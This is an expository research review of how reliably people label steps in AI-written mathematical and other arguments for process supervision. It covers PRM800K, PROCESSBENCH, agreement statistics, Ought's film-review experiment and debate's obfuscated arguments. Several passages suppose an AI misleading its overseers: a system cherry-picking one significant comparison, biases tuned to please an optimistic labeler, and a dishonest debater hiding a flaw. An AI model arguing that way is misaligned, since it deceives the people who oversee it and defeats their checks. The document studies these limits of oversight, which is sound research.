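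So PRM800K contains information about where mistakes are, which a reward model can learn and apply to solutions from other models. This counts in the labelers' favor, and the 78.2% alone doesn't establish it. But on the hardest of the four problem sets in PROCESSBENCH, the PRM located only 29.8% of first errors, although it accepted about 86% of the correct solutions.

### A model in place of the labelers

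Lightman and colleagues needed many sets of labels on the same solutions to compare the two kinds of supervision on equal terms. Collecting these from people would have cost too much, so they had their large PRM label the solutions and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. The small models were pretrained with about 200 times less computing power than the large one.

For each set of solutions, the researchers made three sets of labels:

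- Step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected. It rejected a step if it put the chance of a negative label above 20%.
- One label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.
- One label per solution from a check of the final answer.

The small reward models trained on step labels picked more right answers than the other two groups, however many solutions they had trained on. Since the first two groups learned from the same judge and the same solutions, the first group's advantage over the second must come from knowing where the error is. This is the best evidence in either study that step labels are good training data. The second group also did noticeably better than the third, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the large PRM rejecting solutions that reach a right answer through wrong reasoning.

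The experiment is only indirect evidence about how reliably people judge steps. The large PRM learned from human labels, but it applied one standard to every solution, whereas a group of labelers includes people who are tired, careless or unusually strict. If the labelers tended to miss the same kinds of mistakes, the large PRM could have learned to miss them too and passed this flaw on to the small PRMs. The final test would reveal the flaw only where it led the small PRMs to choose wrong answers.

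The researchers used the same setup to test how they chose solutions for labeling. They estimated that focusing on convincing solutions with wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it also changed the human labelers' task.

### What OpenAI's labelers had to go on

OpenAI's labelers could see the correct final answer to each problem but not a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues explain that the final answer can help labelers resolve misunderstandings. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the data, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer. For most of the rest, labelers could tell from the answer that there was a mistake somewhere, so if they reached the end without finding it, they knew they had missed something and could go back.

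This makes the task much easier than judging steps in a solution that may or may not be sound. A labeler who reads an unfamiliar argument without an answer key has to decide when to stop looking for errors. OpenAI's labelers mostly didn't have to make that decision, so we can't tell from their labels how often people would have stopped too early.

The labelers had also passed the screening test, which required them to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. During the main phase, OpenAI gave them further test problems and prepared teaching material based on their common mistakes.

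A pass mark of 75% is only a minimum, so we can infer little from it about the admitted labelers' average accuracy. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of around 80% for the accuracy of PRM800K's labels. The labels were good enough to train a useful reward model, as one would expect if many of the mistakes were random.

The rule against computations that are hard to verify also made steps easier to judge. Under OpenAI's full instructions, a labeler should be able to check a step in no more than about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator or a quick search for a theorem. If the labeler needed pencil and paper, the step was "bad", even if it was true.

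PRM800K's labelers were supposed to reject a difficult step if they couldn't follow it, so they didn't have to decide whether it was right. This is a good rule for anyone who wants readable solutions, but it means that the label "correct" stands for something like "correct, and a person can quickly see that it is". The dataset therefore doesn't measure how well the labelers would have judged steps that take ten minutes to check. It can still contain steps that a labeler wrongly believed to be easy and correct.

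The answer key matters in one of the instructions' examples, a three-step solution to x² + x = 0. The first step factors the equation as x(x + 1) = 0. The second step is that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. The third is the conclusion that x = −1. The first two steps are true, but the instructions tell labelers to reject the third because the solution omits x = 0, which is also a root. A labeler with both roots in the answer key would be unlikely to miss the omission. Without the key, the labeler would have to notice the missing case after approving each of the preceding lines.

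Labelers could also give up on a problem that was taking too long, and the training set left out this unfinished work. That was reasonable for training a model, but if labelers gave up more often on hard problems, the remaining data overstate how well people can judge the whole range of solutions.

### The "negative alignment tax"

Lightman and colleagues cited the PRM's higher score as evidence that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's announcement suggested that this advantage could encourage developers to adopt the method.

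The experiments support only the part of this claim about performance. They counted correct final answers, and nobody checked whether the solutions chosen by the PRM contained sounder reasoning than those chosen by the ORM. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where OpenAI's announcement also appeared, fairly objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and bore on safety only by analogy. DeepMind did measure the reasoning, and the PRM and ORM did almost equally well.

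The word "tax" also leaves out the cost of the labels. The ORM's training labels came from an automatic answer check, while the PRM needed hundreds of thousands of human judgments. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labeling explains why DeepMind found no clear advantage in final answers. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision's advantage appeared as the number of step labels grew. Developers who can check answers automatically may reasonably prefer outcome supervision because it is cheaper. *VeriGate* (2026), which tries to combine the two methods, describes outcome rewards as hard to exploit when the answer checker is trustworthy, whereas PRMs can be biased and exploitable.

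In later tests, the benefit was smaller outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues used a PRM trained on PRM800K to weight the votes among 16 solutions to each college-level multiple-choice question. Compared with an unweighted vote, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by less than half a point in law, history and philosophy. Their own PRM, which was also trained on step labels from many subjects, did much better in law, so the weak results reflect what the first PRM had learned rather than a limit of process supervision. However, a language model with access to the correct answers produced those additional labels, so the experiment did not show whether people could have judged the legal and philosophical steps.

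## How reliably do people find the wrong step in a mathematical argument?

Mathematical results are very easy to judge with an answer key. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people compared 400 short answers with reference answers, and their agreement on the mathematics questions had a kappa of at least 0.95. People agree far less on which step of a difficult solution is the first wrong one. They usually agree on whether the solution contains a mistake, but they choose the same step only about half the time.

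A labeler who marks a wrong step has to notice that something is wrong and then work out where. Some instructions also ask what kind of error it is. These tasks can come apart even in a very short argument, such as this invented proof that if n² is a multiple of 3, for a whole number n, then n is a multiple of 3 too:

1. Suppose n is not a multiple of 3.
2. Take n = 3k + 1, where k is a whole number.
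3. Then n² = 9k² + 6k + 1 = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1.
4. So n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and is not a multiple of 3.
5. Therefore n² is never a multiple of 3 unless n is.

The proof omits numbers of the form 3k + 2, such as 5. One labeler might mark step 2, because it introduces only one of the two cases. Another might mark step 5, because its conclusion covers both. They could also describe the same gap as a missing case, an invalid inference or an unproved claim. The theorem is true, so checking the result would not reveal that the proof is incomplete.

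### Noticing, locating and naming an error

In a pilot study reported in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six labelers judged 18 AI-written solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI systems. Pairs of labelers agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the first wrong step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighboring steps count as a match. Labelers also classified the kind of error, but they used just two of the categories for about three quarters of their answers, so the researchers dropped those labels as too uninformative.

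Exploratory reasoning, where one approach fails and the solution moves on to another, caused the most disagreement. The researchers decided that an abandoned approach isn't an error in itself, but that a false claim made along the way is. They also decided not to mark a plausible claim as false just because the solution doesn't fully justify it. Under that rule, the invented proof might contain no wrong step, since every line in it is true. PROCESSBENCH instead counts a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity.

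Agreement followed a similar pattern in university mathematics. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), two qualified mathematicians with access to reference solutions independently judged 180 AI-written answers to textbook problems, most of which asked for proofs. They agreed on whether to accept an answer 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. When both rejected an answer, they named the same first wrong step 52.8% of the time and were at most one step apart 76.9% of the time.

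Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, tested AI systems on research-level problems. Graders judged each solution as a whole and answered eight yes-or-no questions about it, four of them about kinds of error. To check reliability, several people independently graded the solutions to 18 problems, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. These figures exclude cases where either grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable".

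| What people judged | Yeadon and colleagues: physics | Fang and colleagues: university mathematics | Schmitt and colleagues: research mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final result right? | 93.0% | – | 93.7% |
| Is there an error? | 85.9% | 89.4% | – |
| Which step is the first wrong one? | 43.4% | 52.8% | – |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 64.3% | 76.9% | – |
| What kind of error is it? | Dropped | – | 66.7% to 74.4%, depending on the kind |

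People may be even worse at naming errors than at locating them, although the table seems to suggest the opposite. Two graders will often agree on a yes-or-no question about one kind of error even if both are guessing. In the main results of IMProofBench, graders reported calculation errors in fewer than 20% of each model's solutions. If two graders each reported such errors in a random 20% of solutions, they would agree 68% of the time, and the real graders agreed 70.4% of the time. The rate may have been different among the solutions that several people graded, but agreement on calculation errors could have been little better than chance.

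Agreement on which step is wrong is clearly better than chance. In their main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels that two AI models produced by debating each solution. When the physicists and the models both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from random choice.

How much these disagreements affect training depends on the labeling rule. Suppose one labeler places the first error in a nine-step solution at step 4 and another places it at step 5. If every later step also counts as incorrect, as in the DeepMind data, they disagree on only one of the nine labels. Under first-error labeling, each supplies only one negative label, and they put it on different steps. Both still mark the first three steps as sound, but the reward model gets contradictory labels for step 4, and negative labels are its only direct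 examples of wrong steps.

### What PROCESSBENCH left out

Zheng and colleagues recruited labelers with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics for PROCESSBENCH and required them to pass an examination. The labelers only had to find the first error in a solution, not solve the problem, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how a correct solution would proceed, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers then gave them reference solutions but still told them to check every step.

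This is direct evidence against the premise that people can tell a sound step from an unsound one without seeing the result. These labelers knew much more mathematics than most people a company could hire to label steps, and the problems came from school and competition mathematics, not research. They still wanted to know where a good solution would lead before they judged individual steps.

Three labelers first checked each solution and marked either the first wrong step or "no error". If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth labeler and, if needed, a fifth, until three had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. For the remaining solutions, the table shows how often the first three labelers all agreed.

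| Problems | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad, hardest set) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Labelers can agree more easily on a sound solution because there is only one way to call it sound, whereas a flawed solution with nine steps has nine places to put the error. Labelers who disagreed about a flawed solution may have disagreed about whether it contained an error or about where the error was, and these figures don't separate the two. If all three labelers missed an error, the solution would also be counted as a sound one with perfect agreement.

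Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, which makes every figure in the table look better. Solutions on which the first three labelers agreed always passed the agreement rule, while almost all the discarded ones were solutions on which no three of the five labelers gave the same answer. Across the whole benchmark, the first three labelers agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions. If the remaining solutions were 70% of the original set, the first three agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they judged.

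A simple model suggests that the discarded solutions were also unusually hard to judge. Suppose that each labeler independently gives the answer that eventually wins with probability q. The chances that the third matching answer comes from the third, fourth or fifth labeler are then

q³, 3q³(1 − q) and 6q³(1 − q)².

Among solutions that reach three matching answers, the share settled by the first three labelers is therefore

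1 / [1 + 3(1 − q) + 6(1 − q)²].

For flawed solutions in the hardest set, this share was 47.8%, which corresponds to a q of about 0.76. For sound solutions in the same set, q is about 0.93. But if labelers had a q of 0.76 on every solution, five of them would leave only about 10% of solutions unsettled. The researchers discarded about 30%, even with the easier problem sets included. Labelers must have judged many of the discarded solutions much less consistently than the ones kept in the benchmark.

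In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems, labelers agreed that a solution contained no error even though its final answer was wrong. The researchers discarded those solutions too. The low rate is a limited check on accuracy, because the labelers had the reference answer and could tell that something was wrong with these solutions. It shows that they nearly always marked some step as wrong, but not whether they chose the step that contained the error.

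### The time a careful judgment takes

*Hard2Verify* covers much harder material: proofs that leading AI models wrote for recent olympiad and university competition problems. Labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. That time includes a first labeling and three rounds of review, and labelers could consult the official solutions. In its instructions for PRM800K, OpenAI expected a labeler to check a step in about 30 seconds.

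The benchmark's strict standard accounts for some of the difference. A step that says one thing follows from another earns no credit unless the solution has properly justified and applied the earlier result, so a labeler has to look up or reconstruct the conditions of every theorem the model mentions. At 16 minutes a step, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K (800,000 steps) would take more than 210,000 hours, or over 100 years of full-time work for one person.

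*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1,000 hours of expert time to grade over 1,300 AI-written proofs at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Its 48 graders worked only on problems in their own fields. Two graders judged each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. Graders scored each proof from 0 to 1 and marked where the errors were.

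On the scoring scale, whether a proof passes depends on the kind of error it contains. A proof that fails to explain some small fact scores 0.9 and passes, but one with a small, isolated logical error scores 0.75 and fails. Two graders could therefore find the same gap in the invented proof and score it differently. One who considers the missing case a trivial omission might pass the proof, while one who considers step 5 an invalid inference would fail it.

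Graders also applied their own standards. The rubric allowed a proof to skip steps that a specialist would find trivial, but graders often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a model used an advanced theorem to avoid the central part of the argument. In complex analysis, however, they let models leave standard steps implicit, while some AI graders penalized the omissions. Whether a step counts as missing evidently depends on what readers in a field expect a proof to spell out.

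Experts who grade competition proofs with a detailed marking scheme agree fairly well on how serious the errors are. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five people with experience in national or university competitions graded 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. On the 41% of proofs that more than one of them graded, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 olympiad solutions in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts' scores matched 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

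Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% when graders only mark a competition proof as right or wrong. This is close to the 89.4% in Fang and colleagues' data, so expert readers of AI-written proofs may typically disagree about one time in ten.

### From agreement to accuracy

All of these figures compare one person's judgment with another's. Measuring accuracy requires arguments whose flaws the researchers already know.

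The theorem about multiples of 3 comes from such an experiment. Annie and John Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for it and asked whether each was a proof. The students were right 46% of the time at first, which is about chance level, and 81% of the time by the end of the interviews, after going back over the arguments. The Seldens concluded that the students had paid too much attention to surface features. The sample is tiny, but the improvement suggests that people can judge proofs much better with more time than they do at first.

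Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge whether arguments were valid proofs. Besides checking whether each line followed from the last by formal rules, they sometimes reasoned informally or tested a claim on examples. They also read an argument differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written it.

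This habit could mislead labelers, because AI-written proofs can contain elementary errors in expert-sounding prose. Schmitt and colleagues found that a typical flawed solution in IMProofBench contained just one unjustified assumption or false claim, which usually made the problem much easier and was often introduced as a "well-known result". Several models sometimes made the same mistake independently, so a reader who compared their solutions could take the agreement as evidence that the claim was correct.

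Even professional mathematicians may disagree about whether a proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who accepted it were less confident than those who rejected it, but they usually kept their verdict when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

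In these disagreements, the people who accepted the argument had seen the objection and didn't consider it fatal. The disagreements would therefore remain even if labelers read more carefully or were shown the problem's answer. A project can settle them by writing a rule, as Yeadon and colleagues did for unjustified claims. The labels would then be more consistent, but they would reflect one standard of proof among several.

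Ospanov and colleagues also tested graders on flawed proofs that a language model had written to lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two experts graded 50 of these proofs. Their scores never differed by more than one point, but came within one point of the intended score only about 83% of the time. Either the experts misjudged some of the errors in the same way, or the language model planted errors that were more or less serious than intended. In both tests, two graders agreed more closely with each other than with the benchmark's labels.

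Graders rarely say they are unsure. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect and could flag any verdict as uncertain, but they flagged fewer than 3% of proofs. If experts disagree on about one proof in ten, most disagreements must be between people who are both fairly confident. Asking labelers to flag doubtful steps would therefore catch only some of the unreliable labels.

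### Errors in proofs that experts had accepted

Experts have accepted proofs that turned out to have gaps, even though published proofs get more expert attention than any labeler could give a model's solution.

One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) called it the longest proof in mathematics and described a group of mathematicians partway through rewriting it. Specialists had announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but nobody had published a full treatment of one major case, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved that case in *The Classification of Quasithin Groups* (2004), which is more than 1,000 pages long. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller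 gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because of a miscalculation about one group.

The experts had therefore been right about the theorem and wrong about parts of its proof, the opposite of what we would expect if steps were always easier to judge than results. Mathematicians have many reasons to trust a major theorem besides having checked each line. It fits with other results, people use it for years without running into contradictions, and a specialist can often see how to repair a local mistake. A single line in a long paper has much less of this support, and readers have little reason to notice a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.

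Mathematicians can also test a proof by translating it into a formal language that a computer can check step by step. According to a forum post by Wheeler (2024) about the New Scientist article *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, the mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir found the error while translating the proof for a computer. Mathematicians quickly repaired it.

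Sometimes it's debatable whether a step flagged by a computer is an error. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (QOSHE, 2026), a repost of a Fortune article, reports that Axiom Math's proof-checking system flagged an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann made in a 1976 proof without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap. They replied that the assumption made sense and that Aumann would have known it was true. A labeler following the rules of *Hard2Verify* would have marked the step as wrong, while an expert reading for the main idea would fill in the missing argument without noticing.

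These cases don't provide an error rate for expert readers. Mathematicians usually read a published proof to understand or use it, not to look for its first wrong line, and computer checks that find no errors get less publicity. The cases do show that wide expert acceptance doesn't guarantee sound steps. They also suggest that labelers are most likely to miss an error when the conclusion is true.

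### When a step is easier to judge than a result

The final result is easier to judge than the steps when there is a reliable answer key, but answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A labeler who trusted a wrong answer key would look for a mistake in a correct solution and might mark a correct step as wrong.

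A right answer also becomes a less reliable sign of sound reasoning as problems get harder. In PROCESSBENCH, labelers found a wrong step in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions that reached the right answer. The share rose to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking the reasoning therefore requires reading the steps, and labelers agree least about the steps on the hardest problems.

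Faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer is especially hard to label. In the main study by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of 237 solutions combined a right answer with faulty reasoning. After comparing the physicists' labels with the AI models', the lead author had to decide the final label for 16 of those 24 solutions (two thirds), but for only 26 of the other 213 (about one in eight).

Some results are easy to check without an answer key. In the earlier fraction problem, the flawed solution gave a numerator of 7, which makes the denominator 3 × 7 − 7 = 14 and the fraction 1/2, but the problem asked for 2/5. A reader can see in a few seconds that the answer is wrong, while finding the mistake in the algebra takes longer. The same is true of factorizations, solutions to equations and many puzzles.

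A single step is easier to judge than the result when the step can be checked directly and the result can't. One problem in IMProofBench asks for a formula for the number of stable graphs (a kind of graph used in algebraic geometry) with exactly three edges. When the formula's variable is 10,000, the answer is 111,198,615,276. Nobody could judge that number by looking at it, but anyone with the formula and a calculator could confirm in a minute or two that substituting 10,000 produces it.

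People also agree well on steps that are short and need little background. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people labeled errors in the steps of AI-written solutions to logic puzzles, and each pair agreed 89% to 93% of the time. This is raw agreement, which would be high anyway if most steps had no errors. Still, everything a person needs to check a puzzle step is usually on the page.

A single step can be hard to judge because it may contain nearly all of the problem. To solve the graph problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 first computed some values with a program. It then concluded from theory that the formula had to be a cubic polynomial whose coefficients change in a repeating cycle of six, and fitted the polynomials to computed values. A labeler could repeat the computation and the fitting without knowing much about the subject, but judging the claim about the formula's shape requires understanding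 why the count should behave that way, which is most of what the problem was meant to test. Dividing the solution into smaller steps wouldn't help unless GPT-5 also wrote out the argument for that claim.

Steps that cite other people's work can be even harder to judge. When Schmitt and colleagues looked into disagreements between their graders, they found that some of the second graders had rejected a solution because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied to the problem. The people who wrote the problems, who normally do the grading, are less likely to make this mistake because they know the literature around their own questions. A labeler from outside the field may not know that literature, and so can find a one-line citation harder to judge than a page of algebra.

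## Can every step look right when the argument is wrong?

A labeler who is usually right about single steps can still be a poor judge of a long argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and the labeler flags wrong steps 80% of the time and sound steps 2% of the time. On average, the labeler makes 0.8 correct flags and 99 × 0.02 = 1.98 false ones, so only about 29% of the flags are correct.

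The same labeler would reject most sound arguments of this length. The chance that 100 sound steps all pass is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If one step is wrong, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 3%. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence that an argument is sound.

First-error labeling adds another difficulty, because the labeler stops at the first flag. If the wrong step is equally likely to be anywhere among the 100, the labeler reaches it only 43% of the time. The labeler's first flag is on the wrong step in 35% of cases and on a sound step in 63%. If a reward model were trained on such labels, most of its negative examples would be sound steps.

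### Longer arguments need more accurate labelers

The table gives the highest false-alarm rate that meets each of two modest standards. For the second standard, the argument again has one wrong step, which the labeler catches 80% of the time.

| Steps in the argument | Sound arguments pass 90% of the time | At least half of the flags are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.81% |
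| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.080% |

An argument ten times as long needs roughly a tenth of the error rate per step to be equally likely to be sound. The middle column also shows the limit on how many errors labelers can miss. If 0.11% of approved steps are unsound, independently of one another, then 90% of approved 100-step arguments have no unsound steps.

Voting helps a lot if labelers err independently. With three labelers like the one above, a majority would wrongly flag only 0.12% of sound steps and would catch 90% of wrong ones. About 88% of flags on the 100-step argument would then be correct, and sound arguments of that length would pass 89% of the time. But at 1,000 steps, sound arguments would pass only 31% of the time. And if 1% of sound steps look wrong to everybody, at most 37% of sound 100-step arguments would pass, however many labelers vote.

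The expert labelers of PROCESSBENCH probably had a false-alarm rate below 2% per step. On its hardest problems, the first three labelers unanimously accepted 80.1% of the sound solutions. If those solutions had ten steps each and the labelers raised false alarms independently, each labeler's rate was about 0.7% per step. A single labeler would then accept a sound 100-step argument about 48% of the time. That estimate is probably too favorable, because the labelers had reference solutions and some cases were discarded.

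Even a fairly short argument can be wrong when most of its steps are right. Solutions in *Hard2Verify* averaged about nine steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Errors tended to appear after a few correct steps.

A wrong step doesn't always ruin an argument. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the whole proof, from recoverable ones, which are local defects that the proof may survive. A reward model that multiplies step scores or takes the lowest one can't make this distinction unless the labels contain it. A labeler who sees one step at a time often couldn't tell whether an error is fatal, because that depends on how the faulty claim is used in the rest of the argument.

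### Errors that no single step contains

Unlike the wrong arguments discussed so far, some contain no wrong step, or at least none that looks wrong by itself.

One kind of error is an omission. The earlier proof about multiples of 3 covers numbers of the form 3k + 1 but omits those of the form 3k + 2. A labeler who checks only whether each line is true will approve every line. To catch the error, the labeler has to notice that a case is missing.

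Selective evidence can also make every step look right when the argument is wrong. Suppose an AI system compares the sales of two shop layouts in 20 different ways when the layouts make no difference. By the usual statistical standard, each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The system then reports only one such comparison, describes the calculation accurately and recommends the layout that did better. A labeler could repeat every calculation in the report and find no mistake.

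A word can also change its meaning between steps. Consider this invented argument:

1. The training program reduced unemployment in the town by 10%.
2. When unemployment falls, more people have jobs.
3. So the program helped people find jobs.

Step 1 may be true if "unemployment" means the number of people who claim benefits, and step 2 is usually true if the word means the number who want work and have none. If the program only removed people from the benefit rolls, the conclusion is false. Two labelers who judged steps 1 and 2 separately would each choose the sensible reading, and neither would see that the readings differ.

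Small biases can compound even when every step is nearly right. If a forecast multiplies ten estimates and each is 10% too high, the result is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the truth. A labeler who accepts any estimate within 10% of the correct value would approve all ten. To keep the result within 10% of the truth, each estimate would have to be less than 1% too high. A system that has learned to produce estimates that an optimistic labeler likes will make its errors in one direction, so they will compound. If the errors were equally likely to be 10% too high or too low, they would mostly cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.4.

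People who build systems for writing long proofs have run into several of these problems. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system in which language models divide a proof into sections and write them separately. A reviewer model checks each section against its assigned task and the earlier sections it relies on. A separate check then covers the whole proof and the original problem, because individually plausible sections may not form a valid proof. A later section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, definitions may change between sections, a case may be missing, or the proof may establish something other than what the problem asked for.

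Graders can do well by judging a proof as a whole instead of step by step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI graders on 21 proofs that experts had checked. A grader that judged each proof as a whole found the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid ones. It missed the other two, which made false claims that were unfamiliar to the model and looked rigorous. The researchers built a strict step-by-step checker to catch such errors, but it failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. The sample is tiny and the graders were not people, but a strict step checker again raised false alarms.

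### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought ran the most direct test of whether people can judge an argument piece by piece, and later published an essay arguing for process supervision. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues asked labelers to judge arguments about film reviews they had not read.

An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning at least 90% confidence either way. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims that were each backed by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Labelers saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations, while others judged the main claim assuming its subclaims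 were true.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument had three versions: the main claim alone, the claim with quotations, and a full version with subclaims, which averaged 4.2 steps. At least four labelers judged each step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

They also chose, after seeing the data, how to combine different labelers' estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be for the step to pass. For the full arguments, the best settings used almost exactly the lowest estimate for each step and rejected the claim if any step fell below 23%. This accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of the verdicts were correct. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

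The true accuracy of the method was probably lower than 69%. That figure comes from the best of many settings, which inflates it, and with only 49 arguments, chance alone could move it by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy was 55% with the median estimate and a threshold of 75%. The researchers found no clear difference between the full arguments and the simpler version with quotations only, which reached 65% at its own best setting. Both did better than labelers guessing from the claim alone, who judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

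Labelers disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read: on average, they rated most steps more than 50% likely to be true, even steps supporting claims that the experts had deliberately made false. This explains why the best setting relied on the most skeptical labeler. That setting rejected nearly all the false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones, roughly as the arithmetic of false alarms would predict.

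To study the mistakes, the researchers used a less extreme setting, which accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In 8 of the 9 wrongly accepted arguments, labelers had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Overly complex steps also contributed to 8 of the 9.

In one example, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, so the main claim was wrong. The subclaims seem to add up to it, but none of them includes the political statement as the reason for the excitement. The expert who wrote the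 rebuttal couldn't point out this gap, because rebuttals had to consist only of quotations.

In the China example, the labelers who judged the final step could see all four subclaims and still overlooked the gap. Other failures came from hiding the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature people in their twenties. Details that made this clear, such as one character's college degree, were scattered through the review, and rebuttals were limited to 200 characters.

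Judging pieces also caused the opposite mistake, rejecting true claims. A review might show that a film is good by describing its scenes, without any sentence that praises it. Each quotation is then weak evidence, although the whole passage is clear. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections of true claims. The researchers thought that arguments with more steps might help, along with rebuttals that explain what was missing, but they had not tested either.

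The experiment was harder for labelers than ordinary process supervision, in which they can normally read the original problem and all the earlier steps. But it was also easier in one way, because the experts chose claims that suited short arguments and the claims were close to the text. Ought also lists two other flaws: the people who wrote the claims knew the purpose of the experiment, and some labelers saw several steps of the same argument. The results are therefore a better guide to how people misjudge single steps than to how often they do.

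### Flaws that nobody can locate

In Ought's experiment, anyone who read the whole review could have seen what was wrong. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which even an expert who knows that the conclusion is false may be unable to find the faulty step.

Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators were working on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. In its recursive form, the debaters break an answer into smaller claims, choose one they disagree about, and break that down in turn until they reach a claim the judge can settle. If the method works, a person can judge a huge argument by looking at a small part of it. The researchers tried it with human debaters and judges on physics problems.

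They ran into two of the errors described above and found rules to counter them. A debater could present claims that were each true but misleading together. Under the new rules, the opponent could challenge whether the claims supported the answer, instead of having to attack one of them. A debater could also use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later. The opponent could now question a copy of the debater that knew only what the debater knew when making the statement. With human debaters, a teammate who hadn't seen the later discussion took the copy's place.

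They found no remedy for a third problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. Their example uses RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding what divides it.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself. The debater splits this into two claims, that the number has no such factor below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which one to attack without knowing something about the factors. Dividing the ranges further doesn't solve this problem. Almost every range contains no factor, so almost any claim the judge checks will be true.

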